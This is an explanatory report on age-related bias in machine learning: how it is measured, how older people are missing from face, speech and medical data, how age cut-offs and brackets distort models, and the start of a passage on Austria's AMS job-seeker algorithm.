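# Age-related bias in machine learning systems

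## What age bias is and how it is measured

Age-related bias in machine learning is the tendency of systems that learn from data to work less well for people of some ages, or to give them worse outcomes. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, found two instances. Adults aged 55 or over were absent, although they make up 15.6 per cent of the labour force. Women aged 46 to 55 had an impact ratio (explained below) of 0.77, where 1 means that two groups fare equally well.

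Neither finding requires that anyone at the agency disliked older people. A system has age bias if it produces a systematic error or disadvantage for people of certain ages, whatever the cause. This differs from ageism, a word that the American psychiatrist Robert Butler coined in 1969 for "prejudice by one age group toward other age groups", as *Ageism* (2016) quotes him. Taken literally, Butler's phrase covers prejudice against the young too. Many later writers used the word only for the treatment of the old, while others widened it to include flattering stereotypes and bias that its holders do not notice. Amundsen (2025), in *Breaking Bias*, uses the broad sense of stereotyping, prejudice or discrimination against people because of their age, whatever that age is. The broad sense suits machine learning because some systems disadvantage younger people.

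In *AI ageism* (2022), the sociologist Justyna Stypinska proposes a much broader concept with five forms: bias in data sets and algorithms, the stereotypes that people in the technology industry hold, the absence of old age from public debate about AI, the effects of automated decisions on age groups, and the exclusion of older people as users. She argues that the word "bias" on its own makes a social problem look like a technical one. This report covers only data, models and outcomes, although older people's exclusion from design and use also matters. "Older adults" here means people aged 65 and over unless a study uses a different cutoff, as studies often do. For example, Chu, Donato-Woodger and colleagues (2024), in *Strategies to Mitigate Age-Related Bias in Machine Learning*, found data sets whose oldest category began at 50.

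### From data to a decision

To build software that predicts, for example, which patients will return to hospital within a month of going home, developers gather records of past patients. Each record has features and a label. The features are facts the hospital holds at discharge, such as blood pressure or earlier admissions. The label is the answer the software has to learn, in this case whether the patient came back. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes the usual next steps. The developers fit several candidate models to the training data, compare them on records they held back (the validation data), and measure the best one on test data not used in either step.

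Fitting a model means adjusting its internal numbers to minimise the average of J(f(x), y) over the training data, where f is the model, x a record's features, y its label, and J the penalty for a wrong answer. A small group has little effect on this average. Suppose the oldest patients make up 5 per cent of the records. A change that cuts the error rate of the other 95 per cent by one percentage point lowers the average error even if it raises the error rate of the oldest patients by 18 points, because 0.95 × 1 is more than 0.05 × 18. Minimising the average therefore favours the change. This is one reason a model can serve a small group badly even when its training sample mirrors the population exactly, a possibility that Suresh and Guttag point out.

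Data can still reveal a person's age after the age column is deleted. A graduation year does, and a long list of prescriptions may too. Such features are called proxies for age. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain in their textbook chapter *Classification* that many features, each only slightly related to a group, can together predict membership in that group with high accuracy.

The finished model produces a score, such as a 35 per cent chance of return, but the hospital needs a yes or a no, so someone has to choose a decision threshold, the score above which the system acts. If missing a patient is as bad as making one needless follow-up call, the threshold that minimises total harm is 50 per cent. If missing a patient is worse, the threshold should be lower, but the hospital cannot tell from the data which error is worse.

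### The measures

A hypothetical example illustrates most of the measures. Hiring software screens 1,000 applicants, and we assume the employer later learns which of them could have done the job.

| Age | Applicants | Suitable, invited | Suitable, rejected | Unsuitable, invited | Unsuitable, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 800 | 320 | 80 | 80 | 320 |
| 50 and over | 200 | 60 | 40 | 10 | 90 |

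The selection rate is the share of a group that gets the favourable outcome, here an invitation. It is 400 out of 800 (50 per cent) for the younger group and 70 out of 200 (35 per cent) for the older group. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the comparison group, here 35 / 50 = 0.70. By a common rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.80 is a sign of adverse impact. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), which governs bias audits of hiring software in the city, always uses the most-selected group as the comparison group. For software that scores applicants without selecting them, it replaces the selection rate with the share of a group that scores above the median. The audits it requires cover sex, race and ethnicity, but not age.

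The false negative rate is the share of true cases that a system misses. The software rejects 40 of the 100 suitable older applicants (40 per cent) and 80 of the 400 suitable younger ones (20 per cent). The false positive rate is the share of non-cases that a system wrongly flags. The software accepts 10 per cent of the unsuitable older applicants and 20 per cent of the unsuitable younger ones. Most of this disparity is hidden in overall accuracy, which is 80 per cent for the younger group and 75 per cent for the older. An auditor might accept that gap, even though the software rejects suitable older applicants at twice the rate of suitable younger ones.

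Whether false positives or false negatives do more harm depends on what counts as a "positive". In hiring, a false negative means a suitable applicant is rejected, whereas the more harmful error in software that courts use to flag likely reoffenders is a false positive. Employers don't find out how rejected applicants would have performed, so audits of hiring software mostly have to rely on selection rates and impact ratios.

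Ratios are also unstable when a group is small, as the oldest group often is. In one of the New York rule's worked examples, the tool selects seven of the 17 women in a category, for an impact ratio of 0.789, just below the 0.80 line. Selecting one more woman would have raised the ratio to 0.90.

A risk score is calibrated if, for example, about 20 per cent of the people given a score of 20 per cent turn out to have the outcome. A score can be calibrated for a whole population but not for a group within it. For example, 1,000 people might have a score of 20 per cent, 900 of them younger and 100 older. If 170 of the younger people and 30 of the older people fall ill, the overall rate is 20 per cent, but the rate is about 19 per cent among the younger people and 30 per cent among the older people, so the score understates the older people's risk.

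Barocas and his co-authors explain that when an outcome is more common in one group than in another, a score that is calibrated within each group generally cannot also have equal error rates across them, and better modelling cannot remove the conflict. Suppose a medical score takes only two values, 10 and 40 per cent, both accurate at every age, and the system flags everyone above 30 per cent, whatever their age. Among 1,000 younger people, 900 score 10 and 100 score 40. The system misses 90 of their 130 true cases, or 69 per cent. Among 1,000 older people, 500 have each score. The system misses 50 of their 250 true cases, or 20 per cent, but it wrongly flags 300 of the 750 healthy people, or 40 per cent, compared with 7 per cent of healthy younger people.

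Systems that estimate a number need another measure, the mean absolute error, which is the average size of their errors. If software guesses 30, 62 and 70 for people who are 33, 60 and 81, it is off by 3, 2 and 11 years, and the mean absolute error is 5.3 years. This measure doesn't show whether a system guesses too young or too old, because it leaves out the direction of each error.

### Five kinds of bias

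Measuring a gap between groups does not identify its cause, and the remedy depends on the cause. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with a story about two engineers. One has a smile detector that misses too many women's smiles, and she improves it by collecting more pictures of women. Her colleague, whose hiring model underrates women, collects more records of women, but his model does not improve. His labels were ratings by biased human assessors, so more of the same labels could not help.

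Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning*, compiled a long list of causes, partly from Suresh and Guttag. Chu and colleagues looked for five of them in studies that had tried to reduce bias against older adults:

- Representation bias is error that arises because a group is too rare in the training data. Data from smartphone apps can miss older people, who are less likely to own a smartphone.
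- Evaluation bias is error that stays hidden because the test data also lack the group. A face-matching system that fails on everyone over 60 still scores 98 per cent on a test with 98 younger faces and two older ones.
- Aggregation bias comes from treating a varied group as if it were uniform. A category of "60 and over" gives one description to a 62-year-old at work and a 90-year-old in a nursing home.
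- Measurement bias comes from recording or labelling something in a way that misses what was meant. If doctors put an old patient's low mood down to age and never write "depression", a model that learns from their notes will find depression rare among the old.
- Algorithmic bias enters through the model's own calculations and not through the data. Chu and colleagues see a case in two face-tracking methods that received the same extra images of older people with dementia: one improved and the other did not.

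These kinds of bias overlap. Representation and evaluation bias tend to occur together because developers often take training and test data from the same collection. Seven of the eight studies that Chu and colleagues reviewed had this problem. Amundsen cautions that a shortage of older people in the data raises the risk of biased results but does not prove that a given model is biased, because developers can correct for the shortage. Determining whether a model is biased requires testing it on enough older people.

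### How age differs from sex and race

Researchers designed most of these tools with sex and race in mind, and they suit age less well, partly because age is a number. An auditor has to divide it into groups before computing any rate. Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Enough?*, use age as their simplest example of how open that choice is, since an auditor could use one group per year of age or three broad groups, and would still have to choose the cut-offs. According to *Identities are not Interchangeable* (2025), fairness researchers often pick the categories arbitrarily, while the main American law on age discrimination at work sets its cut-off at 40.

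People also move through age groups, whereas they mostly don't change sex or race. Age often predicts the outcome for real reasons, and a heart disease model that ignored it would be worse for patients of every age. The law reflects some of this. In *Is Age Exceptional?*, Dewhurst (2023) describes age as a ground of discrimination that gained protection late, receives weaker scrutiny from courts and has many exceptions, and she disputes the usual reasons for this treatment. Among the European Union equality directives that Regoli and colleagues list, the one on race extends to healthcare, education, goods and services, while the one that names age covers only work.

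A gap between age groups may have nothing to do with ageing. People who are 75 today belong to a different birth cohort from people who are 30, so they had different schooling and first used computers at a different stage of life. Data from a single year cannot separate the effects of age and cohort. Mehrabi and colleagues give an example from Reddit. When researchers grouped users by the year they joined, they found that comments within each group got longer over time. Average comment length across the site still fell, because newer users wrote shorter comments. Someone who looked only at the overall average would wrongly conclude that users wrote less the longer they stayed.

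Age and cohort effects are also easy to confuse in a Norwegian survey that Stypinska reports, in which 74 per cent of people over 70 had no awareness of algorithms, compared with 15 per cent of people in their thirties. A cohort effect seems more likely than an effect of ageing, so people in their thirties who are aware of algorithms now will probably still be aware of them in old age. A model trained on data from today's 75-year-olds would then misjudge the 75-year-olds of 2060. Changes in the face or voice caused by ageing itself, however, will still occur in 2060.

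### When a difference by age is unfair

So not every difference by age is unfair, and there are reasonable arguments for tolerating many of them. One of these arguments does not apply to race or sex. *Longevity and Age-Group Justice* (2023) discusses a principle from the philosopher Juliana Bidadanure: inequality between people at a given moment is objectionable when, and because, it adds up to inequality between their whole lives. If every 20-year-old pays more for car insurance than every 50-year-old, each person who reaches 50 will have paid both rates. People who die young pay only the higher rate, so the argument depends on assumptions about how long people live.

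Age can also be a sensible proxy for ability. Gosseries, in *Discrimination on the Basis of Chronological Age*, thinks this makes most sense when very large numbers of people are involved, as in mass elections. Ordinary people seem to find age more acceptable than race as a basis for decisions. In *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025), participants judged a tool that predicts reoffending. Of the 66 explanations that mentioned age, 62 per cent treated it as relevant and came with a verdict of "fair", compared with none of the 13 that mentioned race.

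Lippert-Rasmussen (2023), in *Moral Equality and Age Discrimination*, considers a society in which all lives go equally well overall but, at any given moment, the young flourish and the old are miserable. This seems unjust, though less so than race or gender discrimination, so Bidadanure adds a second demand that people of different ages be able to stand as equals now, without one group dominating or marginalising another. Treating people differently by age can also affect other groups unequally. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018) discusses whether using age in a reoffending score is unfair, and notes that any policy aimed at young people disproportionately affects African Americans.

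The whole-life argument looks weak for machine learning. It holds only if the same rule applies throughout people's lives, but software changes every few years. People who are 75 now get whatever disadvantage a current system attaches to being 75, but never had the matching advantage at 25. The stand-in argument is also weaker when a system has detailed records about the individual, because age then adds less information. Neither argument applies to a speech recogniser that mistranscribes older people's speech because its developers recorded few older speakers. Its errors provide no information about what those speakers can do, and younger speakers don't benefit from them.

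## Who is in the data and how their ages are recorded

Researchers can count the older people in a data set if it records ages. Park, Bernstein and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Representation and Representativeness of Age in AI Data Sets*, tried to do this for photographs of faces. They read the documentation of 92 data sets mentioned in face recognition papers from 2014 to 2019, and downloaded the 31 that they could still obtain on acceptable terms. Only 24 of the 92 included any information about age. Five documented at least one person over 65, and only one documented anyone aged 85 or over (the oldest-old). By comparison, 13 per cent of people in the United States were 65 or over in 2010, and 1.9 per cent were 85 or over.

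Of 92 data sets, only the Iranian Face Database, from 2007, has documented images of the oldest-old, and they show at most five people. Of its 616 subjects, 7.5 per cent were over 60 and five (0.81 per cent) were over 80. The oldest was 85.

This count covers only what the documentation records, so it probably understates the number of older faces. The other 68 sets may well include some, but without recorded ages nobody can find them or measure how a system performs on them. Where documentation did give ages, the people were mostly young. Twelve sets stated an age range, and the upper limit averaged 56. Another five gave only an average age, and the mean of those averages was about 25.

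Chu and colleagues counted the images in face collections that researchers had used to try to reduce age bias. Counting images gives a better idea of what a model would learn from.

| Data set | Oldest group | Images in that group | Share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FG-Net | 61 and over | 7 | 0.7% |
| MORPH Longitudinal | 60 and over | 5,615 | 1.4% |
| CACD (photographs of celebrities) | over 60 | 2,912 | 1.78% |
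| APPA-REAL | 60 to 95 | 446 | 6% |
| MORPH Academic | 50 to 77 | 3,933 | 7.1% |

MORPH Academic appears to represent older people best only because its oldest group begins at 50. Within each group, the number of images also falls steeply with age. MORPH Longitudinal has 594 images of people aged 70 or over, about 0.15 per cent of the total, and APPA-REAL has 13 images of people in their nineties. Park and colleagues give CACD's maximum age as 62, so its "over 60" group spans only about two years.

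### Newer counts: speech, medicine and the web

Those counts describe data from the 2000s and 2010s. More recent counts for speech data are no better. Common Voice is a project in which volunteers record sentences that researchers use to train speech recognisers. *From Scarcity to Scale* (2026) examined its Pashto collection, which has about 2.4 million clips. People in their twenties and thirties recorded 79 per cent of them, while people aged 60 and over recorded less than 0.1 per cent, roughly 2,200 clips. One volunteer can record hundreds of clips, so the number of older speakers could be very small.

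The pattern in the Pashto data seems to be general. According to *Back to Basics* (2026), working-age adults who speak fairly standard varieties dominate the usual collections for training and testing speech recognisers. The paper introduces a test set with a separate group of older speakers, but the English part of that group starts at age 50. Its creators also hand-picked recordings in which the effects of age on the voice were the dominant feature. That makes sense for a study of ageing voices, but it means the results apply to people who sound old. Recognisers may work better for a 75-year-old with a clear voice than these results suggest.

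Some researchers have started to collect speech from much older people. *SeniorTalk* (2025) contains 55.5 hours of Chinese conversation between people aged 75 and over. *WildElder* (2025) adds 33.7 hours of Mandarin from online videos, most of it from speakers between 70 and 85, with a little from people over 90. *GigaSpeechBench* (2026) includes ten hours of older adults' speech in English and ten in Chinese, but only for testing, so it can reduce evaluation bias but not representation bias.

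Medical datasets tend to include a larger share of older people, because sick people tend to be old. MIMIC-IV is a widely used set of American hospital records. Brown University's *Dataset Demographics* summarises the ages of the 364,627 patients in it as "48 (29–65)", which usually means a median of 48, with the middle half of patients between 29 and 65. If so, about a quarter of the patients were 65 or over, a larger share than in the general population.

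Children are underrepresented in public collections of medical images. Erdman, Heller and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, reviewed 180 such collections. In the 117 with usable ages, children made up 4,558 of 489,743 patients, or 0.9 per cent, although they account for about 4 per cent of imaging examinations in seven American health systems. The researchers could not count children in the other 63 collections because those had too little information about age.

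It is hard to count people by age in the text and pictures that developers gather from the web, because a web page rarely gives its author's age. Park and colleagues think that older people's data are less available online. That is a plausible reason to expect a shortage, but it doesn't show how large the shortage is.

### Why older people are missing

The reasons are mostly practical. Many face data sets come from universities, where students are the easiest people to photograph. A quarter of the 24 sets with age information drew on undergraduates. One consists of 100 students at Korea University, all between 20 and 30. Park and colleagues compare this with psychology, where researchers have long had to ask whether results from students hold for anyone else.

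Researchers who want more faces than a campus can supply often turn to celebrities, because their birthdays are public and photographs of them are plentiful. Datasets with ages worked out from published dates had an average of about 169,000 people each, though their sizes varied enormously, compared with 315 for datasets with ages reported by the subjects. Because of this size, celebrity photographs greatly influence what a model learns about faces. But celebrities may not age like other people, so a photograph of a 65-year-old actor may teach a model little about ordinary faces of that age. Chu and colleagues describe a test in which commercial software underestimated the ages of 100 celebrities by about 15 years. They suggest that the entertainment industry's beauty standards may have contributed to the errors.

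*From Scarcity to Scale* attributes the youth of the Pashto speakers to the way volunteer platforms attract younger people who are already online. Stypińska and Franke (2023), in *AI revolution in healthcare and medicine and the (re-)emergence of inequalities*, point out that the older people in data from smartphones and health apps tend to be healthier and better off than those who are missing. More data from the same apps would include more older people but still miss the frail ones. Stypińska and Franke also cite a United Nations finding from the pandemic that some health surveys leave out everyone over 50 or 60.

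Many clinical trials explicitly exclude older patients. *Eligibility criteria in phase 3 randomized controlled trials in gastric cancer* found an upper age limit, most often 75, in 99 of the trials it reviewed (48 per cent). Stomach cancer mostly affects older people, so these limits exclude many of the patients doctors will treat. The limits were much rarer in trials with North American sites. But a trial with no age limit can still exclude most older patients because of their other illnesses. In the same review, 81 per cent of trials excluded people with kidney disease and 68 per cent excluded those with heart disease.

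*Equiflow* explains that investigators usually justify age limits by older patients' other illnesses and rarely report how the limits affected the sample. *Equity, diversity, and inclusion* cites one estimate of the effect, from 53 trials of imaging for chest pain. The estimate divides a group's share of trial participants by its share of people with the condition, so a value of 1 means proportionate representation. The value was 2.13 for people under 65 and 0.21 for people aged 75 and over. For example, if people aged 75 and over made up 30 per cent of patients with chest pain, they would have made up about 6 per cent of the participants.

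Removing formal age limits would not close the whole gap. *Sex-based and age-based differences in participation* studied recruitment in a Swiss hospital for a heart-rhythm study of people aged 65 to 84. Clinical criteria ruled out the older patients more often, and those who qualified were less likely to take part, especially women over 75.

Older people can be well represented in trials of diseases that mainly affect them. *Evidence on SGLT2 Inhibitors' Efficacy in Older and Frail Patients* reviews trials of a family of drugs for diabetes and heart disease. People aged 75 and over made up 9 and 6 per cent of participants in two early trials, but more than 40 per cent in two later trials on a form of heart failure that mainly affects older people. The review attributes the rise more to the choice of disease than to the passage of time. A developer therefore has to check each trial for older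 participants, because its date and the field's general record are not reliable guides.

### How an age gets into the record

An age label can come from the person, from a document or from a guess. Park and colleagues found that in 58 per cent of the face data sets with age information, the subjects gave their own ages, usually when they came to a studio to be photographed. In another 21 per cent, ages were calculated from public dates. For a film actor, the label is the year of the film's release minus the actor's year of birth. Films often come out some time after they are shot, so the person in the picture is usually a little younger than the labelled age.

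In 13 per cent of the sets, students or paid online workers guessed ages from the faces. Their training and instructions are seldom documented. Some labels were words without definitions, such as "young" and "old" in one set of celebrity faces. CIFAR-100, a widely used collection of everyday images, has the labels "boy" and "man" but no age separating them. Park and colleagues also mention research in which online workers were more likely to call men's faces young and women's faces old. If a label depends partly on sex, comparing "old" with "young" faces also partly compares women with men.

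Software now does much of this guessing. Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025), in *Fairness is in the details*, propose a way to audit face data sets that are too large for people to label. A neural network estimates the age and sex of each face, and a statistical test then compares the ages in the data set with those of, for example, the world's population. They argue that the test must allow for the network's mistakes.

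The network's errors in estimating age matter most for a rare group. Suppose 100,000 photographs include 1,780 of people over 60. The network recognises 70 per cent of them (1,246) and wrongly puts 2 per cent of the other 98,220 people (1,964) in the same group. The auditor then counts 3,210 people as over 60, nearly twice the true number, and about six in ten of them are younger. The data set therefore looks more balanced than it is, and a face recogniser tested on this "over 60" group would mostly be tested on younger people.

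Recorded ages can also be lost when data sets are reused. Of the 180 medical collections in the review by Erdman and colleagues, 16 reused images from older public collections. In eight of these cases, the originals included ages but the new collections left them out. This matters more as developers pool data to train large general models. MedSAM, a model that outlines organs and tumours in scans, was trained on 26 public data sets with nearly 1.6 million labelled images, and the combined collection has no information on the age distribution of its patients. Erdman and colleagues had to go back to the original sources to estimate that about 14 of the 8,508 patients were children.

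### Where the cut-offs fall

Even a correct age may not be kept in full. The people who build a dataset decide whom to recruit and how finely to store ages, and either decision can introduce a cut-off, usually at the older end.

The first cut-off is the upper age limit for recruitment. UK Biobank, a health database used by more than 22,000 researchers, recruited 503,317 volunteers aged 40 to 69 between 2006 and 2010. The older ages within that range are well represented, with 42 per cent of volunteers in their sixties. A model trained on the measurements taken at recruitment can learn what a blood test result means at 65, but it has to extrapolate for an 80-year-old, and the recruitment data can't be used to check whether the extrapolation is accurate.

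Following volunteers as they age partly solves this problem. UK Biobank still follows its volunteers, and the survivors are now roughly between 56 and 89. Researchers can therefore study which signs at 60 come before dementia at 80. But almost nobody in the data was born before 1936, so cohort effects limit what the data can show about being 80.

Sorting exact ages into brackets, ranges that count as one category, adds other cut-offs. The brackets that Park and colleagues found follow no common pattern. A collection of American adults' faces uses 20 to 30, 30 to 45, 45 to 60, and over 60. A Chinese collection, CAS-PEAL, uses 18 to 44, 45 to 59, and 60 to 74. Researchers can't combine the two to study people in their forties, because both split that group at 45 and put the older half with people in their fifties. The younger half is grouped with people in their thirties in the American collection,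 and with people as young as 18 in CAS-PEAL.

The last bracket often has no upper limit. Where it starts determines what is lost:

- In a set called the GUC Light Field Face Artifact Database, the top bracket is "31 and above" and holds 15 per cent of the people. They might all be in their thirties. Nobody can use this set to learn or test anything about old age, or even to find out whether older people are in it.
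- A top bracket that starts at 50 shows that some people are past their forties, but puts workers in mid-career together with people in their nineties. Developers who want to know how their software treats people over 65 cannot find that group in the labels.
- A bracket of "60 and over" comes closer to what most people mean by old. It can still mislead, as CACD does. A developer who reports good results on CACD's oldest group has tested the system on people of about 60 to 62, and the name of the group suggests much more.

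In each case a system that learns to estimate age from such labels has no reason to tell a 65-year-old from a 90-year-old.

Privacy law adds a cut-off at 90. American hospitals can share patients' records without consent if they first make the patients unidentifiable, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) accepts two ways of doing this. The simpler one is to remove a fixed list of details, set out in HHS's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information*. The list includes names, most dates, and "all ages over 89", although a hospital may group these ages into a single category of 90 or older. The hospital must also remove anything that would reveal an age over 89, such as a year of birth. The rule is sensible because a town may have thousands of residents aged 67 but only one aged 104, whose age alone would identify her.

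As a result, a 90-year-old and a 104-year-old have the same recorded age. A model cannot learn how the risk of death changes over those 14 years, and an auditor cannot check whether its predictions get worse. The second method can preserve exact ages for the very old, though it takes more work than following a list. A qualified expert examines the data and certifies that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. In one HHS example, the expert allows ages counted in days from birth in return for less precise information about where people live.

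Stored ages can look exact when they aren't. In MIMIC-IV, every patient over 89 has a recorded age of 91, according to MIMIC's *patients table*. The recorded age is therefore one year too high for a 90-year-old and 12 years too low for a 103-year-old. A developer who hasn't read the documentation could not tell this from a single entry of 91, but a chart of the ages would show an unusual spike at 91 and nobody older.

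Government surveys often top-code age, which means they record everyone above a certain age under a single code. IPUMS CPS, a service that distributes data from the monthly American survey of jobs and households, lists the rules that have applied since 1962. The highest recorded age was 99 until 1987, 90 from 1988 until January 2002, and 80 from February 2002. Since April 2004, people aged 80 to 84 have been coded as 80, and everyone older as 85. A woman of 87 would therefore have appeared as 87 in the 1995 survey, as 80 in 2003 and as 85 in 2005. For the two years when everyone aged 80 or over shared one code, the data can't be used to separate the oldest-old from people in their early eighties. If a model were trained on several decades of this survey, its data would also show a jump in the number of 80-year-olds in early 2002, caused only by the change in coding.

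### How rarity turns into error

Suppose now that the ages are right and older people are merely scarce. As in the earlier example of hospital patients, a small group has little effect on the average error that training minimises. If s is the share of older people, then

average error = s × (error for older people) + (1 − s) × (error for everyone else).

People over 60 make up 1.78 per cent of CACD. If a system got 30 per cent of them wrong but only 5 per cent of everyone else, its average error would be (0.0178 × 30) + (0.9822 × 5) = 5.4 per cent, close to the 5 per cent it would be if the data included no older people.

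Halving the older group's error, from 30 to 15 per cent, lowers the average error by only 0.27 percentage points (0.0178 × 15). Cutting everyone else's error from 5 to 4.7 per cent lowers it by 0.29 points, so if only one improvement is possible, training favours the second.

If 20 per cent of the people who use the finished system are over 60, its average error is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 5 = 10 per cent, almost twice what the developers measured. The improvement passed over in training would have reduced this to 7 per cent, while the one favoured in training reduces it only to 9.8 per cent.

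Training makes a very large number of small adjustments to a model, each intended to lower its average error on a small batch of records. If 1.78 per cent of the pictures show people over 60 and each batch has 32 pictures, more than half of the batches contain no one over 60. The adjustments made from those batches are not based on the model's performance on older faces, and some will undo earlier progress on them.

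The effect of having few older people in the data depends on how flexible the model is. Suppose a voice assistant has to learn a single number, the length of silence that means a speaker has finished. The right length is half a second for younger people and a second and a half for older people, who pause longer between words. If training minimises the average squared error, the best single number is the average of the two weighted by each group's share of the data. With 2 per cent of the data from older people, that is 0.52 seconds, which suits younger speakers almost exactly but makes the assistant interrupt older speakers constantly. Even with 20 per cent, it would be only 0.7 seconds.

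A more flexible model could learn a separate rule for each kind of speaker. Lowering the error for one group would then no longer raise it for the other, and in principle both errors could fall as low as the task allows, whatever each group's share of the data. Large neural networks are flexible enough for this, but they can memorise the few examples they have of a rare group. A network trained on FG-Net may give the right answer for all seven of the dataset's pictures of people over 60 because it has memorised them. Its training error would then be close to zero at every age, but it would still perform poorly on new pictures of older people.

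A test on pictures from the same collection may not reveal this. If 1,000 test pictures had CACD's mix of ages, about 18 would show someone over 60. If the system got five of those wrong, the measured error rate for that group would be 28 per cent, but with so few pictures the true rate could plausibly be between about 10 and 50 per cent. FG-Net has only seven such pictures, so a single mistake changes the error rate by 14 points.

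### When a small share does little harm

A group with a small share of the data does not necessarily have a large error, because a small share of a large collection can still be many examples. The shares in CACD and FG-Net differ by a factor of two and a half, but CACD has 2,912 pictures of people over 60 and FG-Net has seven. If a model needs a thousand pictures to learn the patterns in older faces, CACD has enough and FG-Net doesn't. Giving pictures of older people more weight in training can also offset a small share, but it does not make a set of seven pictures more varied.

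A group may also need few examples of its own if the patterns that hold for other people also hold for it. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) tested how much absence matters by removing disadvantaged groups from training data in eight comparisons across seven standard data sets. They removed a fifth of the group, then four fifths, then all of it, and tested each model on data that still had the full group. They mainly measured the gap between the groups' false negative rates, counting the favourable result as the positive.

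When the group was entirely removed from the training data, the gap changed little in five of the eight comparisons, shrank in one and grew in two. It rose from 8 to 21 points for women in an income data set and from 1 to 6 points for women in a chest X-ray data set.

Wrong labels did more damage. When Ceccon and colleagues relabelled a fifth of the high-earning women in the income data as low earners, the gap rose to 21 points, as it had when they removed every woman. In six of the eight comparisons with that amount of false labelling, the gap was smaller when the group was left out than when it was included, although most of these differences were well within the margin of error. If older people's records contain systematically wrong labels, for example because doctors did not record their depression, collecting more of the same records may make a model worse for them.

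However, the experiment provides little evidence about old age. Its only test of age used German credit data and treated people aged 25 and under as the disadvantaged group. Removing them barely changed the gap, which was 6 points instead of 7, but the results varied so much between repetitions that the test could have missed a real effect of several points. In addition, most of the data sets were tables of facts such as income or past offences, and the same facts may well predict the same outcomes in most groups. This is less likely for faces, voices and bodies, which change with age.

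Erdman and colleagues trained models to detect enlarged hearts in X-rays of adults, then tested them on healthy children. A child's heart is larger relative to the chest than an adult's, so a healthy child's X-ray resembles that of an adult with heart disease. Among children under 11, the models wrongly reported an enlarged heart more often the younger the child was. This happened with every adult data set used for training. Among healthy adults, the rate of these errors did not vary consistently with age.

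A task is also sometimes harder for one age group, so models perform worse on that group even when it has a fair share of the data. This could partly explain why every facial expression recognition model in *Faces or Models?* (2026) did worse on older faces, by similar amounts across two different training sets. The result doesn't confirm this explanation, since both training sets might have had too few older people.

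Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, used three versions of the same archive, each with a different mix of patient ages, to train models to tell cancerous skin lesions from harmless ones. In the first, 35 per cent of the pictures came from patients aged 50 or under and 5 per cent from patients over 80. The second had equal numbers in each of five age brackets, and the third reversed the proportions of the first. The researchers then tested every model on pictures with equal numbers from each bracket, measuring how often it ranked a cancerous lesion above a harmless one. The models did best on the youngest patients and generally got worse as patients' age increased, even when they were trained on the version with a majority of older patients.

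The third version had only 2,348 training pictures, about half as many as each of the others. Patients of 50 or under supplied about 117 of them and patients over 80 about 820, yet the models still did better on the younger group, so a shortage of data can't explain the difference. But the second, balanced version also had about 820 pictures from patients over 80. The third version raised their share from 20 to 35 per cent without adding any pictures of them, so the experiment doesn't show that more data from the oldest patients wouldn't help.

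Raumanns and colleagues suspect that wrinkles, uneven pigment and visible blood vessels hide the signs of cancer in older skin, but their experiment did not test this. The age brackets may also have contributed, because the youngest covers 50 years and the next three cover ten years each. A model may easily tell harmless moles on 20-year-olds from cancers on 48-year-olds because the skin around the moles looks younger, but that cue is missing when every patient is between 61 and 70.

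More data helped one older group. Patients aged 71 to 80 supplied about 470 pictures in the version of the training data that favoured the young and about 820 in the balanced version, and two of the three types of model performed better on this age group after training on the balanced version.

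## Age brackets as inputs to a model

Developers often sort people into age brackets before they train a model, even when the data include exact ages. In the simplest models, each bracket except one becomes a variable that equals 1 for people inside it and 0 for everyone else. The remaining bracket, called the reference group, needs no variable because anyone with a 0 on every bracket variable must belong to it.

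Logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, gives each of these variables a single weight. If people under 30 are the reference group, the model first adds up a total, z:

z = b₀ + b₁ × (aged 30 to 49) + b₂ × (aged 50 or over) + the weights of other features

It then converts the total into a probability, p, between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Everyone aged 50 or over gets the same weight, b₂. The prediction is therefore the same at 50 as at 64 if nothing else differs, but it jumps between 49 and 50.

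The weights are easier to interpret in terms of odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Adding a weight b to the total multiplies the odds by e^b, so a weight of −0.70 roughly halves them.

### Why turning 50 can cost 17.5 points

Suppose the true chance of finding a job falls by one percentage point with each year of age, from 60 per cent at 30 to 26 per cent at 64, and the training data have equal numbers of people at each age. A model given only the brackets 30 to 49 and 50 to 64 will predict the average for each bracket.

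| Age | True chance | Predicted chance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60% | 50.5% | 9.5 points too low |
| 49 | 41% | 50.5% | 9.5 points too high |
| 50 | 40% | 33% | 7 points too low |
| 64 | 26% | 33% | 7 points too high |

When a person turns 50, their predicted chance of finding work falls by 17.5 percentage points, although their true chance falls by only one. This is aggregation bias, and it is hard to detect because the errors cancel out within each bracket. The model gives everyone aged 50 to 64 a 33 per cent chance, and 33 per cent of them do find work, so the score would appear well calibrated in an audit that used the same brackets.

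A decision threshold can turn these errors into refusals. If an agency pays for training only when someone's predicted chance is above 35 per cent, it will refuse everyone aged 50 or over, including people aged 50 to 54, who should qualify because their true chances are 36 to 40 per cent.

Leaving age out of this model would make the errors larger. Without age or any proxy for it, the model would in effect put everyone in one bracket and predict 43 per cent for all of them, which is 17 points too low for a 30-year-old and 17 points too high for a 64-year-old.

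### The AMS algorithm

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, built a system of this kind to predict job seekers' chances of finding work. It was officially named AMAS, but most people called it the AMS algorithm. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter et al., 2020) traces it to pressure on the agency's budget, which had stagnated while the number of job seekers rose from just under 250,000 in 2011 to about 350,000 in 2017. The labour ministry (BMASGK) presented the system as a way to improve service to clients in its leaflet *AMAS Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem* (2019). In other documents, the ministry also expected it to save money and staff time.

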